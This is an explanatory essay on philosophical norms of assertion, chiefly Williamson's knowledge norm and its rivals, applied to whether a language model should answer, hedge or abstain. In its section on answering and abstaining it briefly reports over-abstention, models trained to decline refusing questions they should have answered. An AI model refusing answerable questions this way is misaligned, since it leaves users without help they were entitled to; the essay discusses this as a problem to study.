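# Knowledge norms of assertion and when an AI system should answer or abstain

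## Assertion, knowledge and the choice to answer or abstain

To assert something is to say outright that it is so, in a way that invites others to rely on it. Telling a traveller "The gate is 42" is an assertion, unlike asking whether the gate is 42 or hoping aloud that it is. Philosophers have long asked what a speaker must have before asserting something, and they call a rule that specifies this a norm of assertion. Timothy Williamson put forward the best-known one, the knowledge norm, in 1996. It requires speakers to assert only what they know. Many philosophers think this rule is too strict, and some think it is too lax.

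The question has become a practical one for builders of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, who must decide when a model should answer outright, qualify its answer, or say that it does not know. Engineers have begun to borrow from philosophers to address it. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of how to get models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong, draws on Williamson's norm to explain what a responsible factual answer requires.

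### What an assertion is

Theorists of language separate the content of an utterance from its force. "You will be more punctual in the future" has the same content whether the speaker is making a prediction, giving an order or issuing a threat, but the force differs. Assertion is one kind of force, and a sentence can lack it even when somebody says it aloud. *Assertion*, Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this point to Gottlob Frege and illustrates it with a conditional: a person who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining. Actors rehearsing their lines and people talking in their sleep assert nothing. A clerk who says "The airline's website gives gate 42" has asserted something about the website without asserting that the gate is 42.

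Guesses are harder to separate from assertions, because a guesser also puts something forward as true. In *Assertion and Convention*, the philosopher Mitchell Green distinguishes the two by the speaker's commitments. The first is liability, which means the speaker is right or wrong depending on how things are. The second is sincerity, which Green calls frankness, and for an assertion it means believing what one says. The third is fidelity, which covers the speaker's later conduct, such as giving reasons when somebody objects and letting others use the claim as a premise in their own reasoning. An assertion carries all three, and a challenger may demand strong justification. An educated guess carries them in a weaker form, since the speaker needs only some reason for it. A sheer guess carries only liability, so a person who calls "heads" can be wrong but doesn't have to give reasons. Someone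 who says "Suppose the gate is 42" can't be wrong, because they have committed only to thinking about what would follow.

A speaker can also take back an assertion, unlike a punch, as Green remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*. A speaker who withdraws a claim no longer has to stand behind it.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, use "guess" more widely, for any answer from someone who is not certain of it, and argue that guessers trade accuracy against informativeness. Many ordinary answers are guesses by this definition. This usage is compatible with the narrower one, because it concerns the speaker's state of mind, while the narrower one concerns what the speaker offers the listener. A program that picks the most likely answer and prints "The gate is 42" has guessed in the wider sense, but its output looks like an assertion to the reader.

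### Knowledge, belief, truth and justification

Explanations of knowledge usually start with the three-part analysis set out in Jonathan Ichikawa and Matthias Steup's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). On this analysis, a person knows that something is so if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

Whether a claim is true depends on how things are, even if nobody can find out. If a coin landed heads and nobody looked, it still landed heads. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, however sure they feel, because it is not prime. Belief here means outright belief, which comes close to treating the question as settled. A football supporter who thinks her team will probably win does not yet believe, in this sense, that it will win.

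Justification is the support that separates knowledge from a belief that is true by luck. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a tossed coin will land tails doesn't know it, even if the coin does land tails. A belief can be justified without anyone having argued for it. Most people know that five plus five is ten, for example, and have never defended it. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, disagree about where the support comes from. Internalists look only at what is in the person's mind, while reliabilists ask whether the process that produced the belief tends to produce true ones. The reliabilist test is easier to apply to a machine, since an examiner can count right and wrong answers without taking a view on the machine's inner life.

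Almost all epistemologists now agree that the three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. Suppose you see that a café clock reads 4.35 and conclude that it is 4.35. It is, but the clock stopped several days ago, and you happened to look during the one minute of the afternoon when it was right. Your belief is true and you have good reason for it, but you don't know the time. Bertrand Russell described such a stopped clock in the 1920s, and the Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a similar example around the year 770. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose short 1963 paper made them famous.

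Gettier's readers tried to repair the analysis by adding a further condition. One proposal was that the belief must not rest on a false assumption, such as that the clock is running. This rules out the café belief, but not the belief of a man who sees a perfect robot dog in a field and so believes that there is a dog in the field, while a real dog lies hidden a few feet away. He seems to form his belief just by looking, without inferring it from a falsehood. Another proposal, which Ernest Sosa made in 1999, is that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief is true in all nearby situations where the person holds it. The café belief fails this test because the same glance a few minutes later would have produced a false belief. But philosophers dispute which situations count as nearby, and no analysis has won general acceptance. Williamson rejects the project of analysing knowledge altogether.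 To compare norms, it is enough that knowledge excludes falsehood and the kind of luck that the café customer had.

### The candidate norms

Williamson gave the debate its form with a schema: one must assert a proposition only if it has a certain property. The rival norms differ over the property. From weakest to strongest, roughly, they are these:

1. The belief norm, which Kent Bach defends, permits an assertion only if the speaker believes it.
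2. The reasonable-belief norm, which Jennifer Lackey defends and Igor Douven defends in a similar form, permits an assertion only if it is reasonable for the speaker to believe it, whether or not it is true.
3. The truth norm, which Matthew Weiner defends, permits an assertion only if it is true.
4. The knowledge norm permits an assertion only if the speaker knows it.
5. The certainty norm, which Jason Stanley proposed, permits an assertion only if the speaker is certain of it, or it is certain on the speaker's evidence.
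6. The know-that-you-know norm permits an assertion only if the speaker knows that she knows it.

Anything a speaker knows is true, and on the usual view she also believes it with justification, so the knowledge norm includes the demands of the weaker norms. The weaker norms do not include one another, so they cannot be strictly ranked. If an airport clerk says the gate is 42 because of a hunch she is convinced by, and she is right, the belief norm and the truth norm permit her assertion, but the reasonable-belief norm forbids it. If instead she read "42" on the departures screen a minute before the airline moved the flight, her belief is reasonable but her assertion is false, so it satisfies the reasonable-belief norm and violates the truth norm. If the screen has frozen but the gate is 42 anyway, she is in the same position as the café customer, and her assertion violates only the knowledge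 norm and the norms above it. If the screen is working, she knows the gate by ordinary standards, though a defender of the certainty norm could still object that her evidence is not of the highest grade.

The "must" in these rules is epistemic: it concerns how the speaker stands in relation to the truth of what she says, and it can conflict with other obligations. Someone who reveals a friend's secret may know that it is true, and so satisfy the knowledge norm while wronging her friend. Lying to save a life is right even though it breaks the norm. Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* likewise allows that assertions are also subject to prudential and moral norms. The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply to evidence, because people who judge whether somebody should have said something usually judge the act as a whole. Jonathan Kvanvig has raised the worry that such judgments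 may reveal little about the epistemic rule alone.

Some philosophers doubt that a single rule governs assertion. Sanford Goldberg argues that the standard varies with what the parties to a conversation can reasonably expect of each other, and Herman Cappelen denies that assertion is a distinct kind of act. Defenders of a single norm often compare it to the rules of chess, but Pagin and Marsili observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* that chess players who disagree can check the rule book, while philosophers of assertion have to argue from which sentences sound odd. This difficulty matters less for AI systems, because a developer can set a rule for a system whether or not human speakers already follow one. The dispute is then about which rule would serve the people who rely on the system's answers.

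### Answering, hedging and abstaining

A language model can answer a question flatly ("The gate is 42"), hedge ("I think it's 42, but check the board"), or abstain, typically by saying "I don't know". People use the same options. Benton points out that "I don't know" is a perfectly good reply to "What time is the meeting?", even though the question is about the meeting and not about what anyone knows. On his account, a speaker who hedges is backing away from the commitment that a flat assertion would carry.

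Machine-learning researchers often define abstention more broadly than philosophers do. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. It classes a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on questions that have no answer or no direct one. Another language model judges the replies, and its instructions count "I am not sure" as abstaining, along with replies that point out a problem in the question. Published abstention rates can therefore include replies that a philosopher would call hedged assertions. Below, "abstain" means to give no answer.

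Wen and colleagues also list reasons for abstaining other than ignorance. In their scheme, a system scores each exchange between 0 and 1 on whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response fit human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all three are 1. The designer chooses how to combine the scores in between. The values score covers the moral "must". For example, a model may withhold instructions for making a poison even if those instructions are correct. Norms of assertion bear on the other two scores, answerability and confidence.

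Engineers use confidence signals to help estimate whether an answer is right. These are quantities inside the model, or percentages that the model states when asked. The simplest policy is a threshold, with the system answering above a set level and abstaining below it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines how open language models respond when a prompt states such a rule, using wordings very close to the philosophers' norms. One instruction tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a given percentage. Another offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so that answering scores higher on average only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. A further instruction contains no number and tells the model to say "I don't know" if it does not know the answer, which is the knowledge norm in everyday words.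 It is unclear whether this instruction requires the same behaviour as any percentage threshold, since the café customer was very likely to be right but did not know.

Because confidence signals are only partly accurate, any policy will sometimes lead the system to give a wrong answer and sometimes to withhold a correct one. Efforts to reduce the first kind of failure can increase the second. Wen and colleagues report two studies in which extra training on examples of declining led models to refuse more questions that they should have answered, a problem known as over-abstention. *I-CALM* makes the trade-off explicit by telling the model in plain language that it gains α for a correct answer, loses β for a wrong one, and receives γ for abstaining. The model receives the same γ whether the withheld answer was right or wrong, so the only penalty for over-abstention is the gain that the model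 missed.

The philosophical norms, as usually stated, each give a condition that an assertion must meet, but none obliges anyone to speak. Some philosophers add that knowledge is sufficient for epistemic permission to assert, but this doesn't create a duty to assert. A chatbot that replied "I don't know" to every question would never break the knowledge norm, but it would be useless. Paul Grice's work on conversation accounts for the pressure to say something. He held that cooperative speakers try to be as informative as the exchange requires and avoid saying what they lack evidence for. These two demands explain why a person who is asked where John spends the summer might reply "Somewhere in Canada" if that is the most specific answer her evidence supports.

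Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs and whether they assert anything, so "the model knows" here means that the model reliably has a correct answer, one it would give again if someone repeated or reworded the question. Everyday speech allows an even looser use. John Hawthorne notes that if a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural reply is the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their grounds. The reliability requirement is stricter because it excludes a single lucky reply.

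Knowing, in this sense, doesn't require confidence either. Colin Radford described Albert, who believes he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth. Radford concluded that Albert knew the date without believing it. Other philosophers deny either that he knew it or that he didn't believe it. A model can similarly have a low confidence signal when a correct answer is reliably available, or a high one when its answer is wrong.

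A system that answered exactly when it knew would avoid both unfounded answers and needless abstentions. Developers cannot simply require this, because the system has to act on its confidence signal, which can be high when the system does not know and low when it does. The problem is therefore which rule should govern the choice between answering, hedging and abstaining. The rule could require knowledge, something stronger than knowledge, or only good enough grounds.

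## The knowledge norm and the arguments for it

Williamson's rule is "One must: assert p only if one knows p", where p stands for whatever the speaker asserts. The colon shows that "must" applies to the whole condition, so the rule prohibits asserting p while not knowing it. In *Knowing and asserting*, Williamson (1996) proposed as a hypothesis that assertion has rules like those of a game, and examined what this would explain. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he compared asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to give it. On this view, knowledge gives a speaker the authority to assert.

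### What "constitutive" means

Williamson calls the rule constitutive of assertion, which requires that "necessarily, the rule governs every performance of the act" (quoted in Marsili 2019, *The norm of assertion*). An utterance is an assertion partly because the speaker is answerable to the knowledge rule, just as pushing a piece of wood is a chess move partly because the rules about bishops and pawns apply to it. Williamson holds that a speech act with a different rule would not be assertion, whereas a convention such as driving on the left could have been different. He also holds that no other rule is peculiar to assertion. Speakers should be polite and relevant too, but those duties come from more general ones.

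A speaker who breaks the rule has still made an assertion. An airport clerk who invents a gate number has asserted that the flight leaves from that gate, which is why passengers can criticise her. Marsili points out that this use of "constitutive rule" departs from an older one, which philosophers take from John Searle, where constitutive rules work like definitions. For example, attacking the king so that no move can save it counts as checkmate. Nobody can violate that rule, because a player who doesn't meet its conditions hasn't given checkmate.

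Marsili thinks that many writers have confused two rules. The first defines asserting p as saying p while under an obligation to know it. The second is the obligation itself, and it is the only one of the two that a speaker can break. He recommends dropping the label "constitutive" because he finds it misleading. The choice between the knowledge norm and its rivals concerns the obligation, so it doesn't depend on the label, and Benton defends the knowledge norm while staying neutral on whether it is constitutive.

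### The evidence from conversation

"Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, yet it could be true, since dogs would bark even if the speaker had never heard of them. G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences, and to the variant "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do".

The knowledge norm explains the absurdity. Anyone who knew the whole sentence would know both halves. Knowing the first half, she would know that dogs bark. But knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known, so if she also knew the second half, she would not know that dogs bark. This is a contradiction, so nobody can know the sentence, even when it is true, and the norm forbids ever asserting it. The variant with "believe" is unknowable for a similar reason, because knowing something involves believing it.

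The fault lies in the act of asserting, not in the content. "If it is raining but I don't know it, I will get soaked" is a sensible thing to say, and in saying it the speaker doesn't assert that it is raining. Rival norms have more trouble explaining the fault. The truth norm, taken alone, permits a Moorean sentence whenever the sentence is true. Benton argues that the reasonable-belief norm does little better, because a person can have good grounds for thinking both that it is raining and that she doesn't know it. He adds examples without the word "know", such as "I hope that John is in his office, but he is not there". If people can only hope for something when they don't know whether it is so, the first half implies that the speaker lacks the knowledge she needs to assert the second.

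Listeners also challenge assertions by questioning the speaker's knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* credits Peter Unger with observing that "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to an assertion, even one about dogs or trains. A speaker can't escape the question by replying that she never claimed to know. If she answers "Well, I think so", her listeners will assume she has replaced her claim with a weaker one. Williamson noticed that these challenges vary in strength. "How do you know?" asks the speaker to show her authority to make the assertion, "Do you know that?" questions whether she has any, and "You don't know that!" denies it. Each is ruder than the one before, which makes sense if knowledge confers that authority.

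Several philosophers reply that people who ask "How do you know?" only want the speaker's reasons. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, finds this reply persuasive, since nobody who has just heard excellent reasons goes on to say, "Yes, but how do you know?" The reply works less well against "You don't know that!" A speaker can't concede that she doesn't know and still stand by her claim. If she says that it is raining, admits when asked that she doesn't know, and then insists that it is raining, she has asserted the Moorean sentence "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" over the course of the exchange.

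The norm also explains why "I don't know" is a good reply to a question that isn't about what anyone knows. Turri says in *Evidence and Argument* that the reply is relevant because it tells the questioner that the listener lacks the standing to answer. He adds that "I can't say" and "I can't tell" serve the same purpose. When God asks Cain where his brother is, Cain answers "I know not" in the King James Bible and "I cannot tell" in the older Geneva Bible. Turri takes "can" here to express permission, but "I can't tell" may just mean that the speaker is unable to work out the answer.

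Questions also link assertion to knowledge. "Is the museum open?" and "Do you know whether the museum is open?" are interchangeable ways of asking for the same assertion, and a plain "It's open" answers both. Stronger and weaker questions don't work this way. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, "Are you certain that it's open?" is a strange way to begin, while "Do you think it's open?" seems to invite something less than a flat assertion. An ordinary question therefore requests knowledge, which is stronger than belief but weaker than certainty. But Turri compares "Do you know what time it is?" with "Can you pass the salt?", which suggests the more modest explanation that both questions ask whether the listener is equipped to help. A defender of the truth norm can agree that people who know the time are the best equipped to say something true about it.

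Jonathan Adler's argument, which Benton thinks has been overlooked, is about how speakers combine what they hear. One detective says that either Miss Scarlett did it or the weapon was a wrench. Another replies that the wrench is too heavy for Miss Scarlett, so it can't be both. If the first claim were merely probable, the reply ought to count against it, because it rules out one way the claim could be true. Suppose the first claim had a probability of 90%, and 50 of those points came from the possibility that Miss Scarlett used a wrench. Ruling that out leaves 40 points out of a remaining 50, or 80%. Yet neither detective hears the reply as an objection. They treat both statements as established and reason from them. This is evidence against a norm that requires only high probability, though Whiting, in *Stick to the Facts*, points out that it fits the truth norm as well as the knowledge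 norm.

These observations do not by themselves establish the rule. Graham distinguishes the claim that speakers who assert something represent themselves as knowing it from the claim that they may assert it only if they know it. Most of the conversational evidence bears directly on the first claim. Williamson connects the two with the general principle that anyone who does something requiring authority represents herself as having that authority, as people do when they give orders. So if assertion requires knowledge, speakers who assert something represent themselves as knowing it.

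Graham describes another possible explanation, proposed by Peter van Elswyk, on which an ordinary declarative sentence contains an unpronounced "I know". "Whales are mammals, I know" then sounds redundant because it repeats the unpronounced part aloud, and a Moorean sentence sounds contradictory because the unpronounced "I know" conflicts with what the speaker says. Graham doesn't defend this theory, but notes that it would account for the evidence without any rule about when people may speak. There is strong evidence that flat assertions present the speaker as knowing, but weaker evidence that a rule requires speakers to know what they assert.

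### Weiner's truth norm

Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, proposes that assertions must be true, and that general norms of conversation explain the rest. The truth norm is stricter in practice than it sounds, because a speaker who must say only what is true should have evidence that it is true. Williamson compares this to a rule against burying the living, under which one had better have evidence that somebody is dead before burying them. The question is whether the speaker's evidence must be enough for knowledge.

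Weiner's best-known case is set in the Napoleonic wars. Benton (2012) describes it in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions* in order to answer it. Captain Jack Aubrey has fought the French navy for years and has watched their ships manoeuvre off Mauritius all day. At two in the afternoon he tells his lieutenant, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." He has no intercepted orders, so he doesn't know this, even if it turns out to be true. Still, he seems to have said nothing improper. Weiner makes the same point with retrodictions, which are inferences about what has already happened. Sherlock Holmes might declare from a crime's style alone that Moriarty committed it, before he has found proof.

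Benton replies that the usual signs of the knowledge norm are present in Aubrey's case too. "The French will wait until nightfall, but I don't know that they will" sounds as bad as the sentence about dogs, and the lieutenant may ask, "How do you know?" Weiner gives Aubrey an answer that sounds acceptable, which is that he doesn't know, but his prediction is that they will. Benton argues that the words "my prediction is" retreat from the original claim. He thinks the original seemed proper because officers in battle have to act on forecasts and everybody knows that they can't know whether those forecasts are true, so nobody enforces the rule.

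Benton and Turri (2013), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, handle such cases by treating prediction as a speech act with a lower standard. On their view, a person may predict something if and only if she properly expects it, which requires evidence that makes it more likely than not. The account can also cover claims about the past, since someone who knows that a match is over but hasn't heard the score can sensibly answer "Who do you predict won?" When the question asks for a prediction, "Boston" is a prediction even without a hedge, and "How do you know?" would be a strange response. Whether Aubrey breaks the knowledge norm then depends on whether he and his lieutenant take him to be asserting or predicting. This saves the norm but makes it harder to test, because a defender can reclassify an apparent counterexample as a prediction. The defender needs independent evidence for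 doing so, such as the wording of the question or the listener's reaction to "How do you know?"

Weiner also has to explain Moorean sentences. He says that listeners expect a speaker to have evidence, and that for most claims the most likely evidence is the kind that gives knowledge. Somebody who says "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" therefore suggests that she knows it and then takes the suggestion back. Whiting objects that taking back a suggestion is normally harmless and often helpful. For example, a professor can write that Jones has nice handwriting and add that he doesn't mean to imply that Jones is a poor philosopher. If Weiner were right, "but I don't know that they do" should clear up a possible misunderstanding in the same way, but it doesn't.

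Whiting nonetheless defends the truth norm, by distinguishing the existence of a warrant from a person's having it. Suppose that Pip opens a cupboard because he thinks he saw chocolate inside. He actually saw toy food, but there is real chocolate hidden at the back. The chocolate gave him a good reason to open the cupboard, but he didn't open it for that reason, because he didn't know about it. Similarly, Whiting argues, if dogs bark, there is a warrant for saying so, but only someone who knows that they bark can say so on the basis of that warrant. On his account, someone who asks "How do you know?" is asking whether the speaker has the warrant, and nobody could have the warrant for a Moorean sentence.

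This account handles the evidence better than Weiner's, but it relies on the principle, which Whiting assumes for the sake of argument, that a fact can be a person's reason only if she knows it. It also brings the two norms close together. They still differ on lucky guesses, but on both views the guesser has gone wrong in some way.

### Doubts about a special rule

Peter Pagin, Herman Cappelen and Alexander Greenberg question whether assertion has a rule of its own. One of Pagin's objections, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns how such a rule could come into force. Nobody can castle unless the rules of chess are in force, because without them the player is only moving two pieces of wood. But people seem to recognise an utterance as an assertion before they judge it against a standard. Nobody decided on a standard, and if the speakers of a language have tacitly accepted one,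 it is surprising that theorists who speak that language disagree so widely about what it is.

Pagin also explains the evidence another way. If people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, then asserting it without knowledge misleads the listener, and misleading people is wrong in general. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, answers that this picks out the wrong fault. Someone who announces, on the odds alone, that her lottery ticket has lost seems to go wrong in her relation to the evidence, which is a different kind of wrong from deceiving somebody.

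Cappelen's doubt is more sweeping. Because people expect different things of speakers in different settings, he concludes that "assertion" does not pick out any act that we need in order to explain how people talk. On his view, there are only sayings, which we judge by whatever standards matter at the time. Benton replies that someone has to explain the evidence using such standards and show that the explanation is better, not just speculate that the standards could explain it.

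Greenberg explains the knowledge norm by treating sincere assertion as a way of acting on a belief. A person who sincerely tells a tourist that the station is round the corner is acting on her belief that it is. People already criticise actions for resting on bad beliefs. In Greenberg's example, critics could fault Theresa May's decision to call an early election in 2017 because she lacked sufficient evidence that she would increase her majority. If one should not act on a belief that falls short of knowledge, then one should not sincerely assert what one doesn't know, and no separate rule for assertion is needed. The account doesn't cover lies, which Greenberg counts as an advantage. Someone who lies to protect people hiding under her floorboards may need to justify the deception, but it would be bizarre to complain that she didn't know what she said.

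Jessica Brown describes a case in which it seems reasonable to act on a belief but not to assert it. Sally has read the timetable and believes that the next train is an express. It matters little to her whether it is, so she can reasonably board it. Then a stranger explains that he absolutely must catch an express, and now it seems that she shouldn't flatly tell him that this is one. Greenberg replies that boarding and telling are different actions with different stakes, so the same general norm can require more evidence for one than for the other. If he is right, the standard for an assertion can depend on what the listener stands to lose.

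Greenberg's conclusion leaves most of the debate intact, since philosophers can still argue over whether the faulty beliefs are those that fall short of knowledge, truth or justification. Much of the debate also remains if the norm is only a social rule, one that a community teaches and enforces. Graham thinks the norm is at least a social rule, and notes that a constitutive rule can differ from the rule people enforce, as with the ban on contact in professional basketball. A social rule could vary between communities or change over time, and the best evidence for it would be what people permit and criticise, which researchers can survey. Graham believes that our social rule does not even require truth.

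Turri argues that the point of asserting things is to pass on knowledge, and that nobody can pass on knowledge they don't have. This argument for the knowledge norm doesn't depend on the comparison with games, and it would apply to any speaker whom people consult to find things out.

### A question about a birthday

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with no search tool for the birthday of a little-known landscape painter. If the model reliably gets the date right, the norm permits it to say "She was born on 14 March". If it reliably gets only the year right, it may say that she was born in 1931 but must not add a day, even if that would make the answer look more complete.

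A model with no reliable answer can still produce a date. A day picked at random has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and if it is right, the truth norm permits the assertion but the knowledge norm does not. The model could comply with the knowledge norm by saying that it doesn't know, but not by stating a date flatly and adding "but I don't know whether that's right". That would be a Moorean sentence, and the user couldn't tell which half to act on. If the model said "My guess would be March", it would be retreating as Aubrey did, and the norm for flat assertions would no longer apply to the date.

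A model with a search tool might find the date on a single amateur website. If that isn't enough evidence for the model to know the birthday, the norm still permits it to report that the website gives 14 March.

A model may give 14 March every time and still be wrong, perhaps because it learned the date from a page about another painter of the same name. The norm forbids the assertion because it is false. But asking again will not expose the mistake, because the model's answers are as consistent as they would be if it knew the date.

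## When a speaker cannot tell whether it knows

People, like the model that has learned the wrong birthday, often lack knowledge without being able to tell. Williamson thinks mistakes of fact are only part of the difficulty. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* he argues that almost no condition is luminous, not even feeling cold, being in pain or knowing something. If he is right, speakers can't be sure of obeying the knowledge norm just by checking before each assertion whether they know.

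### The anti-luminosity argument

Imagine a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She concentrates all morning on whether she feels cold, but the change from one millisecond to the next is too small for her to notice. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, and Johnson (2021), in *Disjunctive Luminosity*, set out Williamson's argument in steps much like these:

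1. **Gradual change.** Divide the morning into moments one millisecond apart, numbered from 0 to n. She feels cold at moment 0 and does not feel cold at moment n.
2. **Luminosity, assumed in order to refute it.** Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does. She is paying full attention, so she knows whatever she is in a position to know about it.
3. **Limited discrimination.** She can't tell how she feels at one moment from how she feels at the next.
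4. **Margin for error.** If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she also feels cold at the next. Otherwise she would have been on the very edge of a mistake, and her belief would have been too unreliable to be knowledge.
5. **Contradiction.** She feels cold at moment 0, so by step 2 she knows it, so by step 4 she feels cold at moment 1. The same reasoning carries her to moment 2, and eventually to noon, when she feels hot.

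If C(i) means she feels cold at moment i, and K(i) means she knows it, step 2 gives C(i) → K(i) and step 4 gives K(i) → C(i+1). Together they imply C(i) → C(i+1), so if she feels cold at the first moment of the morning, she feels cold at every moment of it. Williamson concludes that step 2 is false, so at some moment she feels cold and is not in a position to know it.

Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, explains how to extend the argument beyond temperature to any condition that fades by steps too small to notice, such as a pain that slowly subsides. It also works for a belief that gradually stops being rational as the evidence for it weakens. So the reasonable-belief norm doesn't avoid the problem, because speakers can't always tell whether their beliefs are reasonable either.

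Knowledge can fade in the same way. Suppose a traveller reads "Gate 42" on a departures board and then walks slowly backwards, still looking at it. Close up, she knows the gate by sight, but from the far end of the hall she would be guessing. At the last point where she still knows it by sight, she would lose that knowledge without noticing if she took one more step. Given the margin for error, she knows the gate there but doesn't know that she knows it. This is a problem for norms that require speakers to know that they know. The opposite failure, not knowing and being unable to tell, is easier to show, since the café customer with the stopped clock is already an example.

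Critics who want to save luminosity mostly reject step 4, the margin for error. Some think it resembles the reasoning that one hair can't make the difference between bald and not bald, which seems compelling at each step but leads to absurdity. Berker's more exact criticism is that Williamson derives step 4 from the requirement that knowledge be safe from error, but safety only rules out false beliefs in similar situations. If the woman stopped believing that she felt cold at the very moment she stopped feeling cold, she would never falsely believe that she felt cold. Her belief could then be safe right up to the last cold moment, and step 4 would fail. Berker argues that a defender of luminosity can expect this sort of match, since feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may be closely connected.

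Srinivasan replies that safety also depends on what could easily have happened. In one of her examples, someone looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen that shows rain. She doesn't know that it is raining, because she would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, even if the woman's belief ended at the right millisecond this morning, it could easily have lasted one millisecond longer. On this defence, step 4 rests on an empirical assumption that human beliefs don't track feelings that precisely. Srinivasan says that much of the dispute about luminosity is about what kind of creatures we are.

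The norm of assertion depends less on this dispute than Williamson's wider philosophy does. *Anti-luminosity* rejects his argument about feeling cold but still offers a counterexample to the claim that people who know something are always in a position to know that they know it. Berker's reply is also harder to apply to knowledge of gates and birthdays, because a feeling may be tied to the belief that one has it, while whether a traveller knows her gate depends partly on whether the board is working.

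### Breaking the rule through no fault of one's own

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend asks whether you have any pets, and you say, "I have a cat at home." You have had the cat for years, but thieves took it an hour ago without your knowing. Your answer seems to be exactly the right thing to say, yet the knowledge norm forbids it because it is false. The truth norm forbids it too, and would have permitted you to say that you had no cat, even though you would have meant that as a lie.

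Philosophers call this an unlucky assertion. If the café customer tells somebody it is 4.35, he makes a Gettiered assertion, which is true only by luck. Both speakers seem to have done everything anyone could ask. In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) concludes that the knowledge norm is false, because some speakers assert what they don't know "without being subject to criticism in any relevant sense".

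Defenders of the norm usually reply that these speakers broke it but have an excuse. People break other rules blamelessly too. If you promise to collect a friend from the airport and your car breaks down on the way, you haven't kept your promise, but nobody should blame you. Williamson says the same about the cat owner, who reasonably took herself to know that the cat was at home. *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist* explains that, on his view, an assertion made without knowledge is defective however reasonable it was to make.

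Keith DeRose draws the distinction in terms of two kinds of propriety. An assertion has primary propriety if it meets the norm, and secondary propriety if the speaker reasonably believes that it does. The cat owner's assertion has only secondary propriety. Albert, who believed he was guessing in the history quiz, might show the reverse. If he knew that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, flatly stating the date would have had primary propriety but not secondary propriety, because he didn't believe he knew it.

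The secondary rule is also the one speakers can use when deciding what to say. Benton observes that believing something outright often feels just like knowing it, so a speaker decides whether to assert it by considering whether she knows it. The cat owner did this correctly and still reached the wrong answer.

### Disputes over the excuse

Critics including Lackey and Jonathan Kvanvig think this reply multiplies senses of "proper". If reasonably taking oneself to know makes an assertion proper in some sense, it would be simpler to write that condition into the norm. The reply could also make the knowledge norm very hard to refute. Philosophers test norms against their judgments about cases, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it isn't clear from those judgments whether they concern primary or secondary propriety. A defender of the norm could therefore attribute every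 awkward judgment to secondary propriety.

Kvanvig and Jessica Brown also note that speakers like the cat owner don't seem to owe anyone an apology. Schechter rejects the knowledge norm himself in *No Need for Excuses* (2017), but he finds this objection weak because people don't usually have to apologise for excusable violations.

Mikkel Gerken's objection matters more for machines. He imagines a small child who acts on the belief that there is an apple on the table, when the apple is a realistic fake. The child doesn't deserve criticism. But she may be too young to think "I know that there is an apple on the table", in which case she can't reasonably believe that she has complied with a knowledge norm. If DeRose's secondary propriety were the only source of excuses, she would have no excuse. Gerken's example concerns a norm for action, but Schechter applies the same worry to assertion.

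Williamson's account of excuses doesn't require this thought. He says a norm generates two weaker ones. If people should keep their promises, they should also be the sort of people who keep promises, and in any situation they should do what such a person would do. Someone who breaks a promise while acting as a promise-keeper would act has an excuse, and has a better one if she is a promise-keeper. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* notes that small children seem able to meet such a standard, because it concerns what they are disposed to do and not what they think about their own knowledge. *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms* (2026) also defends an account of excuses based on dispositions.

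Another worry is that excuses become too easy to get. Schechter describes Robinson, who believes through wishful thinking that there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa, and says so when asked about life beyond Earth. Robinson may sincerely think he knows this. If that were enough for an excuse, almost anyone could violate the norm blamelessly. Schechter thinks that Robinson's assertion is proper and only his belief is at fault, but he admits that few philosophers share this view. A defender of the norm can say that Robinson has no excuse, because it was unreasonable for him to think he knew.

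Schechter's main objection is harder to answer. He argues that a speaker who has read a stopped clock ought to give the time when asked, and an excuse for doing something doesn't explain why one ought to do it. A general duty to be helpful might explain this obligation, but Schechter thinks it has the wrong strength. Suppose Smith knows the quickest way to a certain street and gives a stranger directions on Monday. On Tuesday he gives another stranger the same directions, unaware that a burst water main has closed the route. On Wednesday the route is open again and he gives them to a third. Smith knows the way on Monday and Wednesday but not on Tuesday, yet refusing to help seems equally bad on all three days. Williamson says that his derived norms carry less force than the original, so they can't easily explain why the duty is just as strong on Tuesday.

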